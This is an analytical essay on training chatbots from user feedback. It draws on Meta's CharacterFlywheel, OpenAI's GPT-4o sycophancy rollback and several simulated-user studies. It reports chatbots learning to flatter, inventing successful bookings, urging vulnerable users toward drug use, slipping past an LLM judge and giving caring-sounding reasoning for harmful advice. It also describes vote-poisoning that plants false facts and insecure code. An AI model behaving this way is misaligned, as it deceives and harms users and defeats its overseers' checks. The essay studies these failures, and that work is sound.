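Training on real use avoids a problem with simulated environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment. It might then learn habits that suit the simulation but not the job.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Meta, provides a more favourable test of Cursor's argument. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model trained to predict which replies paid annotators would find more engaging. The team optimised version 12 too heavily for this reward. Its replies won 70.7 per cent of comparisons scored by a reward model based on conversations with the public, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent, but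 only 43.7 per cent of those scored by one based on internal conversations. In a week-long A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. The team had also noticed a surge in emojis. It now treats any win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

Real users did expose the problem in that case, because Meta was measuring something other than the reward. With the hearts, the live measure and the reward were the same, so cheating raised both. Cursor's argument seems right in a weaker form: a live test can reveal a hack if the company also tracks an outcome the model wasn't trained to improve. Engagement is a questionable choice for that outcome, since a person can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off.

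Nie and colleagues also considered training directly on predictions of what users would do, and advise against it. They had built models to predict thumbs ratings, hearts, written feedback and whether someone would send another message within ten minutes. They found several problems:

- People often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model for thumbs ratings favoured long answers over questions.
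- People often gave a thumbs-up when they were saying goodbye, so flattery and farewells scored well. This is the same fault that Han and colleagues found with hearts.
- Romantic role-play and image requests drew different proportions of praise and complaint, so the models could predict a rating from the topic without judging the reply.
- If a user was already pleased by earlier replies, the latest one got a high score whatever its quality.

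The team settled for using two of these models, one for thumbs-up and one for continuing the conversation, to help choose among candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning. This limits the damage because the chatbot learns from replies that have already passed other checks and can't keep finding new ways to raise the score.

Cursor trains directly on user reactions and reports that it works. The two companies may disagree because their users are reacting to different things. Giving a heart takes no effort and depends on mood, but a programmer who keeps bad code will eventually have to fix it. Whether an edit survives is therefore harder to fake than a heart, though the broken tool calls show that even a signal that is hard to fake doesn't help if the data pipeline drops the failures. The two companies agree that fresh data is valuable. Nie and colleagues trained otherwise identical models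 on prompts from users of either the latest version or older versions, and the fresh prompts produced 10.6 per cent more engagement per active user.

Meta has found a similar gap between behaviour and preference outside chatbots. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked people, as they watched short videos, how well each one matched their interests. The company's earlier methods for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3 per cent, meaning that slightly more than half of the interests they identified were wrong.

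### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case is much harder to learn from, though it involved far more people. About 500 million were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

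OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company linked this behaviour to mental health and emotional over-reliance, and admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, including an added reward based on thumbs ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

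Changes that pass separate tests can fail together, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan. The primary reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on thumbs ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up a share w of the total, the honest reply scores 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w, so the honest reply scores higher as long as w is below 0.25. If one change sets w to 0.2, the honest reply leads by 0.70 to 0.66, and a test of that change alone would look fine. If a second change then takes a little more weight from the primary reward and raises w to 0.3, the flattering reply leads by 0.69 to 0.65.

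This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but the company did not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. That would have required training the update again without them and comparing the two models, and ideally doing the same for each of the other changes. OpenAI reports no such comparison in its account and calls its conclusions an early assessment. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was, since OpenAI's first statement describes them as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. Meta's experiment is much better evidence that user reactions can change a chatbot's manner than this episode, which people often cite as proof that thumbs-up buttons made ChatGPT sycophantic. However, Meta's experiment involved a different model and a different button.

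Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, reads OpenAI's account as ordinary over-optimisation. He infers that the company trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this reward was too easy to exploit, since reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to raise. Such a model would have to learn from single rated replies instead of the usual pairs, but he sees no reason why it couldn't. Han and colleagues had tested this on a public dataset and found that accuracy dropped by only about 3 per cent. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. Thumbs ratings always work that way, whereas a separate rater has no stake in hearing that someone else's weak business plan is brilliant.

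### Why the tests looked good

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of people who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said it felt slightly off. Their concern was mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to release the update.

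OpenAI says its A/B tests use measures including thumbs ratings, users' choices between two replies, and patterns of use. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of reaction that the update had trained the model to attract. Meta would have made the same mistake if it had chosen its chatbot by counting hearts. An A/B test can reliably show that people prefer a model in the moment without revealing why they shouldn't be given it.

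After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give volunteers early access to some models. Lambert thinks the company handled the aftermath well and dismisses the theory that it deliberately made the model flattering to increase engagement. He also raises the possibility that the update was a better assistant for most tasks and failed badly only when people wanted honest advice about themselves.

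### What OpenAI measured afterwards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that, to reduce sycophancy, the company scored the model's responses to conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts likely to provoke flattery, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less prevalent than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less prevalent for paying users, though OpenAI called these figures preliminary. The card gives no separate results for images or speech, which need their own sycophancy tests.

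The real-traffic figures are more convincing than those from the fixed prompts because they come from a random sample of replies. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so some of the improvement may not have come from the new reward. The model may also have learned to satisfy the scoring method. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, welcomes the end of obvious flattery but warns that training against one visible form of a problem can teach a model to be subtler about it. If OpenAI used similar automatic scoring for the reward and the later measurements, both could miss subtler flattery.

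OpenAI has continued to train on users' behaviour. GPT-5 launched with a router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include when people switch models by hand, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. The router can't make a model's reply more flattering, but it could learn to favour whichever model flatters people more. That effect depends partly on how much weight correctness gets in training.

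OpenAI had also admitted in the post-mortem that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its launch process. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of delusion or mania. It built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use.

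By 2026 OpenAI was also using stored conversations to check models before release. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card describes a pilot in which OpenAI took people's conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. The *GPT-5.5* card reports the same kind of check to estimate how often the model produces content that OpenAI forbids. These tests cover real requests, including ones that no tester would think of. But the new model writes only the last reply in a conversation conducted by a different model, and no user responds to it. The method therefore can't show how flattery builds up over weeks of use, which OpenAI said it had failed to consider in April 2025. Researchers would have to simulate the user as well to continue the conversation without experimenting on the public.

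## Simulated users: what a model learns when approval is the reward

Training a chatbot to encourage gamblers and observing who gets hurt would be unethical, so researchers studying how far approval-seeking can go have one language model play the user and train another on its reactions. This lets them change a single factor, such as the share of users who are easily led, while keeping everything else the same. OpenAI did not isolate a single factor in this way with its GPT-4o update. A limitation of the method is that simulated users may not react as people would.

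### Four situations where honesty costs approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training, in four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy talk.** The user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence, and wants the chatbot's blessing to carry on.
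- **Booking assistance.** The user wants a flight, a hotel room or a table. The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see that it has failed.
- **Action advice.** The user is wondering whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking. Those who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- **Political questions.** The wording of the question reveals the user's politics.

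Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so that training never had to reuse one. Another copy of Llama then took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. For action advice, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini instead because Llama wasn't realistic enough. The score was an average weighted by the probability the simulator assigned to each rating. For example, if it assigned 60 per cent to an 8 and 40 per cent to a 9, the reply scored 8.4.

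Real users rate very few replies, and the simulators imitated this poorly when asked to, so the researchers gave a thumbs-up to the top sixteenth of conversations, gave a thumbs-down to the bottom sixteenth, and discarded the rest. They trained the chatbot on those labels, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

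The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization or KTO, learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write the loss for one reply as

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × [r − z])

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. r is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the reply's current probability to its probability under a reference copy of the model, so it is positive if training has made the reply more likely. z uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's replies to that prompt have drifted overall from the reference. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, which Williams and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds.

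Before training, r and z are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. Suppose an update makes one reply ten times as likely and z stays close to 0. Then r is about 2.3, and the loss drops to 0.44 if the reply had a thumbs-up or rises to 0.56 if it had a thumbs-down. Training therefore makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. This effect weakens as a reply moves far from the reference, consistent with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory that people judge gains and losses against a reference point and grow less sensitive further from it.

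The formula has no term for whether the reply was true or did the user any good.

### What the chatbot learned

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy talk, the chatbot began encouraging whatever the user was tempted to do. When a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit suggested taking medicine from work to sell, the chatbot compared the theft to a temporary loan. In booking assistance, it invented successful bookings, kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or questioned whether the user really wanted to travel. In action advice, it left out the risks, and users took the risky step more often. It also learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme political views.

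Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. An earlier version of the experiment, which simply fine-tuned the model on its best-rated conversations, gave similar results, but more slowly.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In an example from their blog post of the same title, the researchers told the model that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die if he took methamphetamine, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. Training had never involved written reasoning, so the distortion must have come from rewarding the replies. These are selected examples, and the researchers needed an extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning at all. But anyone who checked the model's stated motives for signs of the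 problem would often have found only concern for the user.

### Why it pays to single out vulnerable users

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot for therapy wants encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues split the simulated users into vulnerable and independent groups. The chatbot saw notes on each user, as it might from a memory feature, and the notes on vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on it. Independent users gave better ratings to sound advice.

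The chatbot learned to give vulnerable users harmful advice while treating everyone else properly, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. In one comparison, a model trained with 10 per cent vulnerable users advised a restaurant owner who was struggling to stay off methamphetamine. It urged him to take some if his notes described him as dependent on its guidance, and helped him resist if they described him as open to other ways of coping with stress.

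An invented example shows why training leads there. Suppose a chatbot can reply honestly or tell people what they want to hear, and users give these ratings:

| Chatbot's policy | Rating from each of 98 resistant users | Rating from each of 2 vulnerable users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7 | 4 | 6.94 |
| Flatters everyone | 3 | 9 | 3.12 |
| Flatters only the vulnerable | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

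Flattering only the vulnerable users produces the highest average reward. The increase is just 0.10, which a company could easily mistake for noise, but both vulnerable users now get bad advice every time.

Flattery can raise the chatbot's expected reward even if the chatbot isn't certain that the user is vulnerable. If p is the probability that the user is vulnerable, flattery adds 5 points with probability p and subtracts 4 points with probability 1 − p. The expected reward rises when 5p is greater than 4(1 − p), or when p exceeds about 44 per cent. Any clue that raises p above that threshold is enough to make flattery the better strategy, and resistant users who show the same clue get bad advice too.

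Follow-up experiments with equal numbers of vulnerable and resistant users fit this account. When both groups opened with identical messages and the chatbot had to tell them apart by what they said next, 75 per cent of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with resistant users. In another version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for resistant ones. The chatbot learned this distinction even faster than the one based on notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suspect that describing a user as gullible had initially made the chatbot more careful.

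They also argue in the blog post that the number of vulnerable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5 per cent of its training data. Labelling only the extremes could also increase a small group's influence. Out of 1,600 conversations, 100 would get a thumbs-up. If 32 of the 1,600 were with vulnerable users who gave the highest ratings, 2 per cent of the conversations would supply almost a third of the positive examples.

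### Fixes that failed and tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75 per cent of it in some runs. Harmful behaviour in therapy conversations barely fell, but the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity improved. A company relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

The tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour even without this complication. Training on vulnerable users often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as the original. The test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour. In the comments under the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that adding notes about a vulnerable user to the test questions would make the scores much worse, but reported no result.

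The other approach used GPT-4o-mini to screen conversations and veto the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and they also tried using vetoed conversations as negative examples. These variants often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best, and they failed in two different ways.

In booking assistance, the judge caught the chatbot inventing bookings. The chatbot stopped doing so and instead talked users out of booking, a subtler tactic that the judge missed. A judge based on a current model might well detect it.

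In therapy talk, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. For example, if the judge accepts replies with a harm score of 0, 1 or 2 and users prefer the 2s, the chatbot can learn that a little more encouragement gets a little more approval. It can then go on to produce replies that would score 4 or 5, even though it has never trained on one. This is the more serious failure, because a better judge with the same cut-off wouldn't prevent it. But any company tracking the share of vetoed conversations would notice, since it climbed to almost 100 per cent in therapy talk. The same judge could also have blocked most of those replies from reaching users.

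### When nobody says what they want

Real users are seldom labelled as gullible. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot can't see which users want flattery. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to comfort simulated users, with the user's final emotional state as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from 0 to 50 per cent.

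They then showed the chatbot 1,000 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a quarrel and the community decides who was at fault. Half the posters were at fault. The original model cleared 34 per cent of them, and training without validation-seekers left that figure about the same. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points.

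The chatbot did not lose its ability to tell the two groups apart. A standard measure of that ability, d′, converts both rates into positions on a bell curve and takes the difference. The original model cleared 61 per cent of the posters who were not at fault, which gives

d′ = z(0.61) − z(0.34) = 0.28 + 0.41 = 0.69

When validation-seekers make up half of the training users, Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply rates of roughly 79 and 50 per cent, and a d′ of about 0.81. The chatbot still distinguished the groups at least as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with either one. Asking it to be honest did not measurably reduce the increase. Among at-fault posters, the rate rose by 11 points for those who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who did not ask.

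When the researchers stated the user's goal during training, the chatbot again tailored its verdicts to that goal. It cleared at least 96 per cent of validation-seekers whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals.

A minority of users could shift how the chatbot treats everyone, and how large it must be depends on how much flattery annoys the others. In the invented example, the threshold is 44 per cent if flattery loses 4 points with the other users, but about 17 per cent if it loses only 1. In this experiment, the other users had little chance to object, because the method compares several conversations with the same user and the chatbot rarely challenged anyone in any of them.

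Zhang and colleagues' study is a useful retest because it changed the model, the training method, the simulator and the task. It reproduced two of the earlier findings, that chatbots target users when they can identify them and that standard benchmarks miss the harm. The Qwen models' scores on a common sycophancy benchmark moved by no more than about 4 points, while their endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25. The study didn't retest the 2 per cent result, since the smallest nonzero share tested was 12 per cent, and it didn't repeat the veto experiment. The researchers tried penalising endorsement of users, but they don't recommend it because the results varied so much between runs. Although the study is recent, its models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current chatbots.

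### Poisoned votes

A user can also exploit this kind of training on purpose. The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' experiments could only write prompts and vote on the replies. Because everyone shares the same weights, those votes changed the answers that other people would get.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them poisoned. One false claim was about an animal that doesn't exist. When the model had to choose between this claim and the truth, it picked the claim 5 per cent of the time before this training and 51 to 65 per cent afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For fake financial news, the figure rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so an ordinary test of the model's abilities would not have revealed a problem.

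These numbers are less alarming than they look. Guessing between two options scores 50 per cent, so a result of 51 per cent may mean only that the model had become unsure. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the false facts mostly disappeared, showing up in 16 per cent of answers even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned. Insecure code was the exception. After only 200 poisoned votes, the model skipped a security check in 60 per cent of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

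They also repeated the attack with Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that learns from pairs of replies. The effect was far smaller, at 11 per cent on two-option questions and 5 per cent on open ones, although they describe it as comparable.

The attack depends on a company training directly on raw votes, without filtering out suspicious prompts or limiting the influence of one account. No single person could cast a tenth of the votes on a popular chatbot, but the attack also worked with a much smaller share. After training on 100 poisoned votes mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake financial news 73 per cent of the time. As with vulnerable users, the number of examples seemed to matter more than their share. Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards of commercial systems, and their ordinary votes came from a public dataset.

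Using larger models might not help. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen et al. (2025) compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were more susceptible to poisoning. However, their attacks used harmful fine-tuning data, which is a stronger means of attack than votes.

### Are simulated users too easy to fool?

An obvious objection to the Williams experiment is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the chatbot's bad behaviour was to be expected. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works and risky choices that reliably turn out well. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

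There is good evidence that simulated users differ from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative, seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and gave higher ratings than people did. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76, while people scored about 93 when compared with one another. GPT-4o-mini, which Williams and colleagues used for action advice, scored 72. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that swapping one simulator for another changed an agent's measured success rate by almost 9 percentage points.

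However, generous ratings alone wouldn't teach a chatbot to manipulate anyone. The Williams experiment selected the best- and worst-rated conversations, so adding 2 points to every rating wouldn't have changed which ones it selected. The effect depends on whether users rate harmful replies above good ones, and Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks provide little evidence about that. The simulated users' lack of pushback is more relevant, because a real person might ask for a confirmation number and catch the chatbot in its lie before leaving a rating.

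Williams and colleagues' main reply is that the result requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide some evidence that such users exist. They used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. In a separate set of rated conversations, the share of thumbs-ups was higher than average for those that could leave a person with false beliefs, or in which the person handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

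Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgement in ways that they often regretted. So people do give lower ratings for harm that they notice in time, but a misled person may not notice. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a better answer, and it didn't train a model on the ratings. Still, one in 300 would be more than 3,000 conversations in every million, which could be enough for a model to learn from if the number of examples matters more than their share. A Meta chatbot had already learned a bad habit from real users' heart reactions, though needless goodbyes are much less serious than encouraging drug use.

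Williams and colleagues also cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) as evidence from real people, but that evidence has since become weaker. The study reported that training on human preferences made a model better at convincing human evaluators without making it more accurate. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious faults in the experiment. Carroll had also co-led the Williams study. In the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never received the stories at all. The model therefore had little chance to become more accurate, and learned to be more convincing instead.

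After they fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They re-ran only one of the original settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They still think that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they distinguish users from the paid annotators whom Wen and colleagues had in mind. A user may have spent an hour telling the model what they want to hear, which an annotator usually has not done.

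## Learning from stored conversations

Chat logs contain many more follow-up messages than ratings, and academic researchers use two public collections of real chats to study how useful these messages are for training. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models by questioning them. WildChat comes from a free service that gave people access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their logs. WildChat is probably closer to what a company stores, because people used the service for everyday tasks, while LMSYS-Chat-1M contains more odd test questions.

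### How often a follow-up contains feedback

Estimates of the share of WildChat follow-up messages that contain feedback range from under a fifth to nearly all. Liu and colleagues labelled every message after the opening request in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. The open model that Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used in *WildReward* classed 82 per cent of 10,000 WildChat follow-ups as neutral, 17 per cent as negative and 1 per cent as positive. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classed 26.5 per cent of all WildChat messages as renewed attempts with feedback, which is about 36 per cent of follow-ups.

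Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request as a complaint, while Peng and colleagues call a message neutral unless it expresses a clear opinion. The 34 WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues read were also unusually long, with about six user messages each, compared with an average of 2.5 turns in the whole collection. Long conversations consist largely of complaints. Jin and colleagues classed 83 per cent of messages after the fifth turn as renewed attempts with feedback. A company that trains on follow-ups will therefore learn disproportionately from people who had to repeat their requests.

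All three studies found that praise is rare, and some of it rewards replies the model shouldn't have given. Liu and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity scorer on 6,000 prompts and found that those leading to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. In the examples they read, people tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, some users who were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules (a jailbreak) praised it to encourage it to continue. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would reinforce some of those replies.

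### Complaints about correct refusals

Negative feedback has the opposite fault, since people also complain when a model rightly refuses. At first glance the problem seems minor, because Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3 per cent of replies in both collections and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

Peng and colleagues show that a few such complaints can still do a lot of damage. They turned WildChat follow-ups into WildFB, a dataset of 186,000 training examples, and trained a reward model on it. Each example has a score from 1, for an outright rejection, to 4, for clear satisfaction. The reward model estimates the probabilities that a reply deserves more than 1, more than 2 and more than 3, and adds them to 1 to get the reply's score. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6.

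Before training, another model checked the complaints and corrected about 572 that objected to a proper refusal, roughly 0.3 per cent of the data. Peng and colleagues then retrained the reward model without the corrections and tested both versions on pairs of replies.

| Test | With corrections | Without corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the refusal when the request is harmful | 90.4% | 28.5% |
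| Prefers the helpful answer when the request is harmless | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the uncorrected reward model had learned to prefer harmful answers to refusals. The corrections mostly fixed this, but they also made the model favour refusing harmless requests much more often. Refusals are so rare in the logs that the model probably learns about them mostly from a few hundred examples.

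The balance is also fragile. Peng and colleagues used a separate step to find hidden approval in neutral messages. Removing it cut the score on harmful requests from 90.4 to 68.3 per cent, although the step wasn't designed to affect refusals. This is the best direct evidence that ordinary chat logs can weaken safety. However, the result is for a reward model with 4 billion parameters, and a chatbot trained on its scores might have other safeguards. Meta's heart data had the same bias, so the problem can occur with or without a feedback button.

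### Training on what people complained about

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful, beyond the fact that someone complained. For each training run, they had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the users' requests in 20,000 conversations. In one version GPT-4o-mini saw only the original request, and in another it also saw the first answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers.

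They tested the results on MTBench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and harder. GPT-4 graded the answers. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

| Training | Vicuna, MTBench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MTBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised replies | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
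| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best MTBench scores but did clearly worse on WildBench than answering random requests afresh. The results with LMSYS were similar, except that Mistral didn't benefit on MTBench either. Much of the improvement over the untrained models came from copying GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, rather than from feedback.

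Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already well specified, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows these requests less closely. Another of their results supports this. They asked a reward model to compare new answers to WildChat requests, written with and without the user's complaint in view. It preferred the answer written with the complaint in view 9 per cent of the time when it saw only the original request, and 44 per cent of the time when it also saw the complaint.

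A follow-up often adds information that the first message left out. Suppose someone asks for a packing list and then explains that the trip is to Norway in January. A list of warm clothes is a better answer for that person, but a model trained to give it in response to the first message alone will also give it to people going to Spain, who don't need it.

Jin and colleagues got better results from a similar idea. They had Llama 3.1 8B revise its answers in response to follow-ups, then used Direct Preference Optimization to train it to prefer the revisions to the originals. They discarded any revision that scored below the original on a reward model, and gave Llama a summary of each user's tastes so it could learn which kind of person a change suited. In a version for mathematics, simulated users pointed out which step was wrong without correcting it, and average accuracy on four reasoning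 tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. Jin and colleagues describe filtering out poor data as essential.

Both studies tested the trained models for helpfulness but not for safety or sycophancy. Liu and colleagues did examine the toxicity of the prompts, and they focused on complaints partly because of what they found in the praise.

### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

Self-distillation from user interactions, the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues developed, needs no labels, new answers or reward model. It relies on the fact that a language model can often see what was wrong with an answer once it has read the user's reply. One round of training works like this:

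1. The model answers a message, and the program records the probability it gave each token.
2. The user sends another message.
3. The program adds that message to the original prompt, labelled as a message from the future, and has the model calculate how probable each token of the same answer is now.
4. The program compares the two probabilities for each token and updates the weights.

The comparison is a log-ratio:

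signal for a token = ln(probability with the follow-up) − ln(probability without it)

In the earlier example of a user who wanted only YES or NO, suppose the question was whether water is wet and the model replied "YES, water is wet." With invented numbers, the model originally gave "water" a probability of 0.30, but gives it only 0.03 after seeing the user's objection. The signal is

ln(0.03) − ln(0.30) = −3.51 + 1.20 ≈ −2.30,

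so the update makes that token less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.60 to 0.90, its signal is about +0.41, and the update makes it more likely. Each update moves the probabilities only slightly. But it changes them for the original prompt, without the objection, so the model should gradually learn to give the short answer before anyone complains.

An irrelevant follow-up has little effect. When a user asked for an email to a colleague and then asked what 27 times 4 was, the signals were close to zero throughout. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues noticed that a change of subject sometimes produced a weak positive signal. A user who gives up politely and moves on could therefore count as slightly satisfied.

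For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used *WildFeedback* (2024), a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up, which left 14,000 conversations and around 50,000 interactions, each consisting of the conversation so far, a reply and the user's next message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the models in the experiment were rescoring other models' replies. They acknowledge that this makes the update only an approximation of the method.

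AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's, IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The hard prompts come from Arena-Hard and cover mathematics and coding.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
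| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned version | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, preference-trained version | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-4B improved most on AlpacaEval but did worse on hard prompts, perhaps because a smaller model is worse at working out what a follow-up implies. Qwen3-8B's score on hard prompts also fell, from 14.0 to 13.4, when the researchers trained it on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead of the selected ones, though its AlpacaEval score still rose to 50.7.

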